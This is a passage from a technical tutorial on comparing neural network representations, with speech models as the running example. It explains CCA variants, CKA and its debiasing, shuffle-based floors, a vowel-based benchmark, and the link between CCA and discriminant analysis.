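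The columns are directions in sample space, with one entry per frame, so any two models that process the same recordings can be compared. CCA and its variants use sample space, and CKA in effect does too.

### Canonical correlations are cosines

Canonical correlation analysis starts by centring both matrices, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. It then looks for weights a on the columns of X and b on the columns of Y that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

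$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,b} \frac{(Xa)^\top (Yb)}{\lVert Xa \rVert \, \lVert Yb \rVert}$$

For centred columns, this fraction is both the correlation between Xa and Yb and the cosine of the angle between them. As a and b vary, Xa and Yb range over the column spaces of X and Y. The highest possible correlation is therefore the cosine of the smallest angle between the two spaces, which is the first principal angle. Each later pair of weighted sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which for centred columns means perpendicular to them. The remaining principal angles are defined by the same constraint, so all the canonical correlations are cosines of principal angles.

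This gives a simple way to compute them. Build an orthonormal basis Q_X for the columns of X and Q_Y for the columns of Y, then take the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Many papers write the same calculation with covariances instead:

$$\rho_i = \sigma_i\left( \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{XY}\, \Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2} \right)$$

Σ_XX contains the covariances among the columns of X, Σ_YY those among the columns of Y, and Σ_XY those between the columns of X and the columns of Y. The inverse square roots of Σ_XX and Σ_YY "whiten" X and Y, rescaling each so that its variance is the same in every direction.

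A researcher can average the correlations or their squares to get a single score. For the two planes, these averages are 0.75 and 0.625, so two papers could correctly report different "CCA similarities" for the same data.

Multiplying X by any invertible matrix mixes its columns but leaves the space they span unchanged, so it has no effect on the correlations. CCA can therefore show that two layers are equivalent even if their individual neurons are very different. But whitening also discards how much the layer varies in each direction. A direction with 0.01% of a layer's variance counts as much as one with 30%, even though low-variance directions may be mostly noise.

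### SVCCA and PWCCA

SVCCA deals with weak directions by removing them before the comparison. The steps are:

1. Centre the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix, which lists perpendicular directions in order of how much the matrix varies along them.
3. Starting from the top of each list, keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance.
4. Run CCA on the two reduced sets and average the correlations over the size of the smaller set.

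The third step is ambiguous in the original paper. Variance is proportional to the square of a singular value, but in their appendix Raghu and colleagues add up the singular values themselves. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.5, adding the squares would keep two directions, while adding the values themselves would keep all three. A paper that uses SVCCA should state which rule it applied.

A comparison that removes weak directions should also report how many are left. Raghu and colleagues imagine a 50-dimensional subspace A and two 200-dimensional subspaces, B and C, that both contain A. The other 150 directions are noise in B and useful information in C. Plain CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Removing weak directions shrinks B to about 50 dimensions and leaves C at 200. The average correlation is still 1 in both cases, because it covers only as many directions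 as the smaller subspace has, so readers need the number of remaining directions to see the difference.

The 99% threshold is also abrupt, since a direction just above it counts fully and one just below it not at all. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity. It takes the canonical variables of X, which are the weighted sums h₁, h₂ and so on that CCA found. After rescaling them to length 1 and correcting small numerical errors so that they are exactly perpendicular, it computes:

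$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j \left| h_i^\top x_j \right|, \qquad \text{PWCCA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i}$$

Here x_j is the column for neuron j. If the shared direction of the two planes had 90% of the weight, the score would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 0.55 if it had 10%.

The case for weighting rests partly on how layers change during training. Morcos and colleagues compared layers at many points in training with their final state, and found that many of the correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early state of a layer with its state halfway through training, and found the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training while the worst-matched kept drifting, so the drifting directions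 are probably noise for the task. In a test on synthetic data, adding unshared dimensions sharply lowered the plain average, lowered SVCCA less, and hardly affected PWCCA.

PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come only from X. Pasad and colleagues got around this in 2021 by computing the score in both directions and averaging. Rotating X also changes the score, because the formula uses absolute values. For example, a direction carried by a single neuron with strength 1 gets a weight of 1, but if a rotation divides the same activity evenly between two neurons, each has a strength of 0.71 and the weight rises to 1.41. Squaring the products instead of taking their absolute values would remove this effect.

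### Regularised CCA on held-out data

CCA chooses the weights that give the highest correlation in the sample, so it also fits chance patterns, and this gets worse as the number of columns approaches the number of examples. When a layer has as many independent columns as there are examples, its columns span the whole sample space and the layer appears perfectly correlated with anything. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that every measure unchanged by all invertible linear maps has this problem. Once two layers both span the sample space, any such measure gives them the same score against any third matrix.

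The remedy is similar to the one for probes: a penalty, and test data that played no part in the fitting. The penalty is a small constant added to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before inverting it:

$$\left(\Sigma_{XX} + \epsilon_x I\right)^{-1/2} \Sigma_{XY} \left(\Sigma_{YY} + \epsilon_y I\right)^{-1/2}$$

Each row of a one-hot label matrix sums to 1, so any 38 of the 39 phone columns determine the last one. The covariance matrix of the labels therefore has no inverse unless the researcher adds a penalty or drops a column.

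For the speech models in the running example, Pasad and colleagues (2022) averaged the activations over the middle third of each phone, to reduce the influence of neighbouring sounds, or over all the frames of each word. They drew three samples of about 7,000 segments and divided each into ten parts. They fitted the weights on eight parts, chose the two penalties on the ninth, and computed the PWCCA score on the tenth. They repeated this three times per sample with different splits, so each published score is an average of nine. Their 2021 study did not split the data, so it in effect reported scores on the training data. The trends across layers were similar with and without splits, which suggests that overfitting affects the size of a score more than the choice of layer, at least with this much data.

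Other researchers have reused this procedure with different labels. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) adds speaker identity, averaging the activations over each utterance. The second matrix can also contain proportions instead of categories. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) describes each word by how often it occurs as each part of speech. "Light" gets 0.52 for noun, 0.41 for adjective and small values for two others. CCA can use these numbers directly, whereas a classifier would need a single label for each word. Larger vocabularies require far more data, though. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses 314,000 word segments for part-of-speech vectors covering 8,500 words, compared with 7,000 segments for the 39 phones.

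Kornblith and colleagues are sceptical of regularised CCA as a general measure of similarity. Tuning the penalties takes extra computation, the result depends on the sample size, and the penalties make it less clear what "similar" means. The singular values of the penalised matrix also stop being correlations and shrink towards zero as the penalties grow, which is one reason to measure the correlations on held-out data instead of taking them from the matrix. These objections matter less when the second matrix contains labels. The aim is then to measure how well weighted sums of neurons track the labels on new examples, so a penalty that improves the tracking is useful.

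### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment fits no weights. It starts from a table of n rows and n columns for each representation, containing the inner product of every pair of inputs. In speech, an entry is large and positive if the layer's activations for two frames point in a similar direction. CKA measures how alike the two tables are. Kornblith and colleagues show that for centred matrices and plain inner products, this comes to:

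$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A. The formula avoids building the tables, which would each have 32 billion entries for an hour of speech, whereas YᵀX has about 590,000 for two layers of 768 neurons.

CKA and CCA use the same angles but weight them differently. Let u_i be the directions in sample space along which X varies, with λ_i the variance along each, and let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then:

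$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j (u_i^\top v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

Suppose the two planes from the earlier example are the column spaces of two layers, and each layer has nine times as much variance along the shared direction as along its other direction. CKA is then (81 + 0.25)/82, or 0.99. If we swap the variances so that the shared direction has less variance, CKA falls to (1 + 20.25)/82, or 0.26. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.625 in both cases, and CKA equals that value only when the variances are equal.

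Regularised CCA lies between CCA and CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that a suitably normalised version equals the mean squared CCA correlation when both penalties are zero and approaches CKA as the penalties grow without limit. They also tested a version of CKA that uses a function of distance instead of the inner product, and it gave similar results in most of their experiments.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists developed to compare brain recordings, also works with pairs of inputs. It lists the distances between all pairs in each representation and correlates the two lists. Its properties depend on the distance: Euclidean distances stay the same when someone rotates the activations, but distances based on the correlation between two activation vectors can change. Procrustes distance instead looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one representation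 closest to the other, and reports the remaining gap:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*}$$

The term with the asterisk is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. A distance of 0 means the representations are identical apart from a rotation or reflection. Researchers usually centre both matrices first and scale them to the same norm, because the distance depends on their overall scale. The version on the right also works for layers of different widths, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey.

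### Comparing two subspaces inside one layer

Testing whether speaker and phone information overlap in a layer requires comparing their directions in activation space. Liu and colleagues compared speaker and phone directions in pairs, but low cosines for every pair don't rule out a sizeable overlap. A speaker direction with a cosine of 0.1 to each of 39 perpendicular phone directions would still have 39% of its squared length inside the phone subspace. Pairwise cosines also don't measure how much variance lies along each direction.

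Mohamed and colleagues designed cumulative residual variance (CRV) to fix both problems. To find out how much phone information is separate from speaker information:

1. Average the activations over all the frames of each phone, and separately over all the frames of each speaker.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the speaker averages, which gives their directions in order of variance.
3. Remove the first speaker direction v, scaled to length 1, from the matrix P of phone averages: P′ = P − (Pv)vᵀ.
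4. Record the share of the phone averages' variance that is left, and repeat with the next speaker direction until none remain.
5. Plot the share of phone variance left against the share of speaker variance removed, and compute the area under the curve.

If s_i is the share of speaker variance along direction i, and r_i is the share of phone variance left after removing the first i directions, the area is:

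$$\text{CRV} = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

A high CRV means that the phone averages barely vary along the main speaker directions. Suppose the speaker averages vary within the first plane of the earlier example, with 90% of their variance along the x axis and 10% along the y axis. The phone averages vary within the second plane, with their variance split equally between the x axis and the tilted direction. Removing the x axis leaves 50% of the phone variance, and removing the y axis as well leaves 37.5%, so CRV is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.375, or about 0.49. If 90% of the speaker variance were along the y axis instead, CRV would be about 0.83, even though the principal angles are the same.

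Real features show the benefit of this weighting. Mohamed and colleagues found that log Mel features, which come from the spectrogram, have more closely aligned pairs of speaker and phone directions than an untrained network does. But the untrained network has the lower CRV because its aligned directions are the top two, which carry much of the variance.

CRV is asymmetric, since removing speaker directions from phone averages isn't the same as removing phone directions from speaker averages. CRV can also compare a set of averages with itself. The result is low when a few directions hold most of the variance, so it measures how evenly the classes spread out.

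### What each measure ignores

The choice between CCA and CKA depends on which differences between layers should count. Raghu and colleagues argued that a measure should ignore any invertible linear map, because the next layer's weights can undo it without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that these maps affect training. Networks learn faster along directions with large variance, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. They therefore argued that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling.

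To support this, they trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starts and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another copy by picking the most similar layer. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, which is roughly chance, and SVCCA at most 15.1%. The gap disappeared when they repeated the test on transformers trained for translation. They took activations at four points within each layer, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of them, by 88.5% to 78.6% at one. Since the speech models here are mostly transformers too, the image result isn't much of a reason to avoid CCA on them.

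The table below draws on the invariances listed by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues. It differs from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues only on PWCCA, which they list as sensitive to the order of the neurons. PWCCA's weights are sums over all neurons, so the order can't affect the result. "Rotation" includes reflections and reordering of neurons.

| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score | Question it suits |
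|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map of X or Y | Do two layers span the same directions, however weak? |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same directions survive the 99% cut | Do the stronger directions of two layers match? |
| PWCCA | Reordering neurons and uniform scaling of X; any invertible linear map of Y | How much of this layer's activity is related to the other matrix? |
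| Regularised CCA | Rotation; uniform scaling if the penalties scale too | Which layer best tracks a set of labels on new examples? |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | Do two layers arrange the same inputs alike, mainly along their strongest directions? |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation and uniform scaling | Do two systems, such as a brain and a network, place the same inputs close together? |
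| Procrustes distance | Rotation; uniform scaling if both matrices are first set to the same size | How far apart are several models, on a scale that behaves like a distance? |
| Principal angles within a layer | One rotation applied to both subspaces; any change of basis | Do two properties share any directions at all? |
| CRV | One rotation applied to both sets of averages; uniform scaling of either | How much of one property would survive the removal of another? |

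## Judging whether a similarity score is high or low

A similarity score of 0.6 between two layers can reflect a close relationship or only noise. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the score has no natural unit and does not measure a named property. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a more direct test, which connects part of one network to part of another and measures how well the combination works. It concludes that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning. The values also depend on the number of inputs, the width of the layers and which inputs the researcher picked.

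### How unrelated data can score 0.6

CCA is most misleading when there are fewer inputs than neurons, because a layer then appears perfectly correlated with anything. Two layers of 768 neurons would score 1 on 500 speech segments, even if one of them contained random numbers.

More data helps only gradually. With 1,000 segments, which leave 999 dimensions after centring, the two subspaces must still share at least 768 + 768 − 999 = 537 directions, so at least 70% of the correlations are exactly 1. In general, if we pair the rows of X with the rows of Y at random, and n − 1 is at least as large as either width, the expected average of the squared correlations is:

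$$\overline{\rho^2} = \frac{\max(d_X, d_Y)}{n-1}$$

With 768 neurons and the roughly 7,000 segments that Pasad and colleagues used, the ratio of neurons to segments is 0.11. Without a held-out split, the neurons' typical correlation with meaningless phone labels would therefore be about 0.33, the square root of that ratio.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found the same problem in simulations with random numbers. PWCCA approached its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs. Width hardly affected SVCCA, but their version first reduces every layer to a small, fixed number of directions. The usual rule of keeping 99% of the variance would protect much less against this problem, because random data vary in almost all directions.

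Although CKA fits no weights, it gives random matrices a score above zero. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this score. For two layers of equal width d compared on n inputs, it is d/(d + n + 1). With 768 neurons per layer, that is 0.61 for 500 inputs, 0.10 for 7,000, and 0.004 for the 180,000 frames in an hour of speech.

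Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers this floor. For any two representations, the average CKA over all possible shuffles of one matrix's rows is:

$$\text{floor} = \frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad D_X = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

As before, λ_i is the variance along direction i, and D is an effective number of dimensions. D equals the actual number if all directions have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. For two layers with 50 effective dimensions each, the floor is 0.10 on 500 inputs. D varies between the layers of a single model, so with few inputs even a comparison among those layers can be biased towards the ones whose variance is spread more evenly.

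The inflation also affects related layers. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which the true CKA is 0.25, but the estimate from a fixed number of inputs approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

### Removing the bias

Scoring CCA on held-out data, as in the previous section, should bring the average correlation of unrelated data down to about zero. Holding out data doesn't help with CKA, which has no weights to fit.

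CKA's bias comes largely from the diagonals of its two tables. Each diagonal entry is an input's inner product with itself, which is always positive, so the tables agree there whatever the data. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. If K and L are the two tables, a ring marks a table with a zero diagonal, and **1** is a column of ones:

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)} \left[ \operatorname{tr}(\mathring{K}\mathring{L}) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{K} \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{L} \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2} \mathbf{1}^\top \mathring{K}\mathring{L} \mathbf{1} \right]$$

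$$\text{debiased CKA} = \frac{H(K, L)}{\sqrt{H(K, K)\, H(L, L)}}$$

Zero now means no more agreement than chance, and small negative values can occur.

The correction can change a study's conclusion. Murphy and colleagues compared brain scans of three people looking at 720 images with the activations of two image classifiers on the same images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the true pairing of scans and images than for a shuffled one. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled pairing and positive for the true pairing in early visual areas. It also matched early visual areas to the networks' lower layers, a pattern that previous research had found but ordinary CKA had obscured. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding random noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA but not its debiased CKA.

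The debiased version can be too low when a researcher observes only some of the neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) finds that the score can then be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations, and proposes a further correction. This bias matters mainly for brain recordings, since a researcher can read every neuron in a speech model.

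### Shuffled pairings as a floor

Shuffling provides a floor for any measure, without a special formula. Gröger and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the true one. For a 5% error rate, the threshold τ is the 191st from the bottom.
4. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

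$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left( \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0 \right)$$

A raw score of 0.65 becomes 0.10 if the threshold is 0.61, but 0.60 if the threshold is 0.12.

Many papers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer speech models have 13 representations each, which makes 169 pairs, and the highest of 169 chance scores is higher than a typical one. The researcher must therefore repeat the search within each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to all layers and recording the maximum each time. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that the raw maximum rose with the number of layers, and that calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum didn't correct this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) later repeated the search within each shuffle for all its measures.

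This calibration undermined part of a well-known finding that language models' representations become more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models, using 1,024 images with captions. After calibration, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that only counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. So the models seem to converge on which inputs are close together, but there is little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

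Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable, which speech frames are not. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and all the frames from one speaker share features, so the 180,000 frames in an hour of speech amount to far fewer independent examples. When data are clustered, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or moving whole groups. For phone segments, one could shuffle the labels within each speaker, so that the floor includes any similarity due to differences between speakers.

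### A second training run as a ceiling

Linear CKA reaches 1 only if two representations are identical apart from rotation and scale. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, will score lower. Their score is a realistic ceiling for comparisons with other models, and it can be well below 1. One experiment on a language model, described in a later section, measured 0.64.

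A score's position between the floor and the ceiling is (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). If the floor is 0.1, a score of 0.6 is 83% of the way up to a ceiling of 0.7, but only 59% of the way to a ceiling of 0.95. This method requires training the model twice, which takes a lot of compute for a large speech model.

A second run is less useful when the other matrix contains labels or acoustic measurements, because the score then measures how well a layer matches something outside the network. The ceiling then depends on how reliable the outside measurements are. One way to estimate the ceiling is to split the recordings in half, measure each half separately and compare the results.

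### A test with a known answer

A similarity score depends on the choice of inputs, even when it is compared with a floor and a ceiling. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how consistent models' similarities are across datasets depends mainly on what the models were trained to do, and less on their architecture or size. When two sets of inputs give different results, there is usually no way to tell which is right.

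In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (October 2026) used vowels because their correct arrangement is largely known. Vowels differ mainly in their first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which depend on the position of the tongue. A program can measure the formants from a recording without using any of the speech models under study. These two measurements place each vowel on a plane, and the researchers fixed the distances between vowels on that plane as their reference before looking at any model.

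They used recordings in 15 languages, from Spanish with 5 vowel categories to English with 28, and compared 27 representations with the reference. For each representation, they averaged the frames of every spoken vowel, then averaged all the examples of each category. They measured the distances between the categories and used RSA to correlate them with the reference distances. These are the median scores over the 15 languages:

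| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| The reference compared with itself | 0.99997 |
| 8 pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| 3 sets of spectral features | 0.85 |
| 4 neural codecs, which compress audio | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 0.76 |
| 9 untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A vision model given spectrograms as images, at two frame rates | 0.33 |

A score of 0.90 is less impressive when spectral features, which involve no learning, score 0.85. Khaous and Wisniewski express the difference as a share of the distance between the untrained networks and the ceiling, which comes to 9.4%. This also makes different measures comparable. The raw gap is 0.047 with RSA and 0.012 with Procrustes, so the advantage of pre-training looks four times smaller with Procrustes. After rescaling, the gaps are 9.4% and 6.7%.

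The choice of vowels mattered more than anything else they varied. To test this in English, they repeatedly drew five of the 28 categories at random and computed the gap between HuBERT and one set of spectral features. The gap averaged 0.0545 in HuBERT's favor, but two random draws differed by 0.146 on average. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the spectral features would score higher in about a third of the draws. Limiting the draws to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the gap's standard deviation only from 0.144 to 0.113.

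The number of vowels had almost no effect on the average gap, which was 0.055 with five vowels and 0.059 with all 28. But the spread shrank a lot, to 0.023 with 20 vowels, partly because any two draws of 20 from 28 share most of their vowels. Five vowels give only ten distances to rank, so the possible scores are about 0.012 apart, and four models tied.

Other routine choices moved the results too:

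- Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and the six strongest by 0.03. HuBERT's lead over untrained copies of itself fell from 0.32 to 0.22.
- Discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds changed the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002. Polish was the only language in which the spectral features were ahead.
- Reporting each model's best layer gives a 25-layer model 25 chances to score well, while spectral features get one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this accounts for 46% of the models' lead.

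The 27 representations ranked in a similar order across two random draws of 14 English vowels, and across two ways of measuring distance, with a correlation of 0.93 in each case. With draws of five vowels, the correlation between rankings fell to 0.54, and excluding the untrained networks and other controls lowered it further to 0.31.

Rankings of languages changed considerably with the analysis settings. Changing the distance measure produced a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.43. For rankings based on the gap between a speech model and spectral features, the correlation was about 0.5 when either the distance measure or the minimum vowel length changed. A claim that a speech model represents Swahili better than Thai therefore needs much more support than a single table of scores.

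The study argues that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of similarity measure. This holds for the size of the gap, but less well for rankings. Among the trained models and spectral features in English, rankings from two draws of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while RSA and Procrustes rankings correlated at 0.64. Switching measures therefore changed the order more than switching vowels did, except with very few vowels. The result about which vowels to include comes from English alone, the only language in the sample with enough categories to test it.

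Someone comparing the layers of wav2vec 2.0 should use the same phones for every layer, then repeat the comparison with different subsets of phones. If the best layer keeps changing, the data don't support choosing one.

### Low scores for equivalent networks

Subspace match, a method from 2018, counts two groups of neurons as an exact match if their activations span the same subspace. It gave low scores for the hidden layers of networks that differed only in their random initialization, even though the networks performed similarly. Johnson (2019) argues in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* that such low scores are to be expected, because networks with identical outputs can have a match of 0 in a hidden layer.

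Suppose two networks each have one hidden neuron and receive the same two recordings. One network's neuron outputs 1 for the first recording and 0 for the second, and the other's does the reverse. The next layer can multiply this output by a weight and add a constant, so both networks can produce the same final output. But the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so the hidden layers have no match.

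Johnson also argues that such subspaces are isomorphic, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other, and that we should therefore treat the representations as identical. This is less convincing, because any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so 100 dimensions of phonetic information would count as identical to 100 dimensions of noise. Centring also fixes the simple case above. The vectors become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which lie on the same line, so CCA would give a score of 1.

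Still, a low score doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. Klabunde and colleagues note that the reverse inference is safer. If two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Changing CKA without changing the network's performance

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA scores can be changed greatly with little effect on a network's accuracy. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, with accuracy falling only to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of CKA scores form pictures of a Christmas tree and a carrot, with almost no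 loss of accuracy.

Moving some of the inputs' activations a long way in a direction that the next layer ignores can lower CKA without changing that layer's output. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so the new direction dominates the score. In one test, Davari and colleagues compared a layer with a copy in which they had shifted the activations for one class of images. CKA fell to nearly 0, even though the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy.

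Moving the representation of a single input far enough has a similar effect. Their formula implies that, for a typical input, CKA then approaches about √D/n, where D is the effective number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 50 effective dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.0007, even though the two representations differ in only one row.

High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a trained classifier had high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network trained on random labels, but the filters looked very different, and probing showed that the other two networks' features were less useful.

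Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never encounter such changes. But extreme inputs occur naturally, and earlier research traced a striking pattern of similarity in large networks to a few dominant images. A quick precaution is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and see whether the score changes much.

### Why comparisons can still be informative

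These problems are most serious when a score is interpreted on its own. If every comparison uses the same inputs and procedure, much of the distortion is common to all the scores, so the differences between them can still be meaningful.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Measures* by checking whether vision models from the same family scored as more similar than models from different families. They used 35 models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether their training used labels. The average scores within and between families differed by 3.95 standard deviations with RSA and 2.33 with an unrestricted linear fit. A difference above 2 is conventionally considered strong. None of the scores was calibrated, but all the comparisons used the same images and activations from each model's penultimate layer, so there was no search for the best match.

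Similarity scores can identify a model's family, and the model rankings in the vowel study were stable. Together, these results suggest that the scores are informative when researchers use them for controlled comparisons. Predicting how useful a model's layers are still requires a test on an actual task.

### A checklist for published scores

- **Which measure is it, exactly?** "CCA similarity" can be an average of correlations or of their squares, and CKA can be ordinary or debiased.
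- **How many independent inputs are there?** For ordinary CKA between layers of equal width, d/(d + n + 1) gives a quick, pessimistic estimate of the floor. Thousands of frames from a few speakers count for much less than their number suggests.
- **If the method fits weights, did the researchers test them on new data?** If not, the score is partly a measure of overfitting.
- **What do shuffled pairings and an untrained network score?** Shuffling reveals chance agreement, while the untrained network reveals how much comes from the architecture.
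- **What is the best achievable score?** Look for a second training run or, with outside measurements, an estimate of their reliability.
- **Did anyone pick the best layer?** The floor should include the same search, and both sides of a comparison should have had the same number of chances.
- **Which inputs did the researchers include, and how did they group them?** The paper should list the categories and any filters, and repeat the analysis with different ones.
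- **Does the result hold with another measure and without the most extreme inputs?** If not, it may depend on a few directions or a few recordings.
- **Is the difference larger than the variation between repeated runs?** A layer that leads by 0.02 isn't clearly better if a different sample of phones moves the scores by 0.05.

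## How the two methods are related mathematically

CCA between activations and phone labels is nearly the same calculation as a linear probe for phones. A comparison between two layers is less like a probe because it uses no labels, but it can still be written as the average agreement between linear readouts from the two layers over a very large set of tasks. Most of those tasks are of no practical interest, so a similarity score and a probe can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of layers.

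### CCA with phone labels is discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a classical method for separating groups. Take a list of weights a, one per neuron, so that Xa is a single number for each frame. These numbers vary partly because the phones have different averages and partly because frames of the same phone differ from one another. If the matrix S_B holds the between-phone variation of the activations and S_W the within-phone variation, LDA looks for the weights that maximise the ratio of the two:

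$$r(a) = \frac{a^\top S_B\, a}{a^\top S_W\, a}$$

CCA between X and the one-hot label matrix looks for the weights a and for 39 numbers, one per phone, such that Xa correlates as strongly as possible with the numbers of the phones being spoken. For any fixed a, the best number for each phone is the average of Xa over that phone's frames, as Stuetzle (1993) proves in the course notes *Connections between Canonical Correlation Analysis, Linear Discriminant Analysis, and Optimal Scaling*. Putting these averages into the formula for the correlation gives:

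$$\rho^2 = \frac{a^\top S_B\, a}{a^\top (S_B + S_W)\, a} = \frac{r}{1 + r}$$

The squared correlation, ρ², is the share of the total variation that lies between phones. It rises with r, the ratio of variation between phones to variation within them, so the same weights maximise both. If the phone averages vary four times as much as the frames within a phone, r is 4, ρ² is 0.8 and the correlation is about 0.89. The later directions also match, and 39 phones give at most 38 directions in total. The statistician Maurice Bartlett first proved the equivalence in 1938, according to *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval* (2020).

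The closed-form probe from the section on training, a regression of the label columns on the activations, is closely related to CCA between the activations and the labels. Stanford's lecture notes *Penalized discriminants* compute the discriminant directions from the fitted values of this regression, so once the probe is trained, CCA with the same labels needs no further information from the activations. When all phones are equally common and there is no penalty, the average of the 38 squared CCA correlations equals the regression's R², the share of the variance in the label columns that the probe's outputs explain.

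The correspondence also holds when penalties are added. Hastie, Buja and Tibshirani (1995) rewrote discriminant analysis as a regression so that any penalised regression method could be used for classification, with speech recognition as one of their examples (*Penalized Discriminant Analysis*). The penalty that Pasad and colleagues add to the activations' covariance matrix in their CCA therefore does the same job as the penalty on a probe's weights. *Flexible Discriminant Analysis* extends the same correspondence to nonlinear classifiers, which is much like replacing a linear probe with an MLP.

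### Correlation and accuracy

One can classify a frame with the discriminant directions by rescaling them so that the spread within phones is the same along each, then choosing the phone with the nearest average. Stanford's *Discriminant analysis* derives this rule from the assumption that each class has a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance. If that holds and the phones are equally common, no classifier is more accurate. A logistic-regression probe also draws straight boundaries, but it fits them directly, without assuming any shape for the classes.

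The assumption also lets us convert a correlation into an accuracy when there are two equally common classes. Correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 then correspond to accuracies of 62%, 77% and 98%. Above a correlation of 0.9, accuracy can rise by only two more percentage points, so the correlation can still separate two layers whose probes are both close to perfect. This conversion doesn't work for the phone scores that Pasad and colleagues report, because those are weighted averages over many directions.

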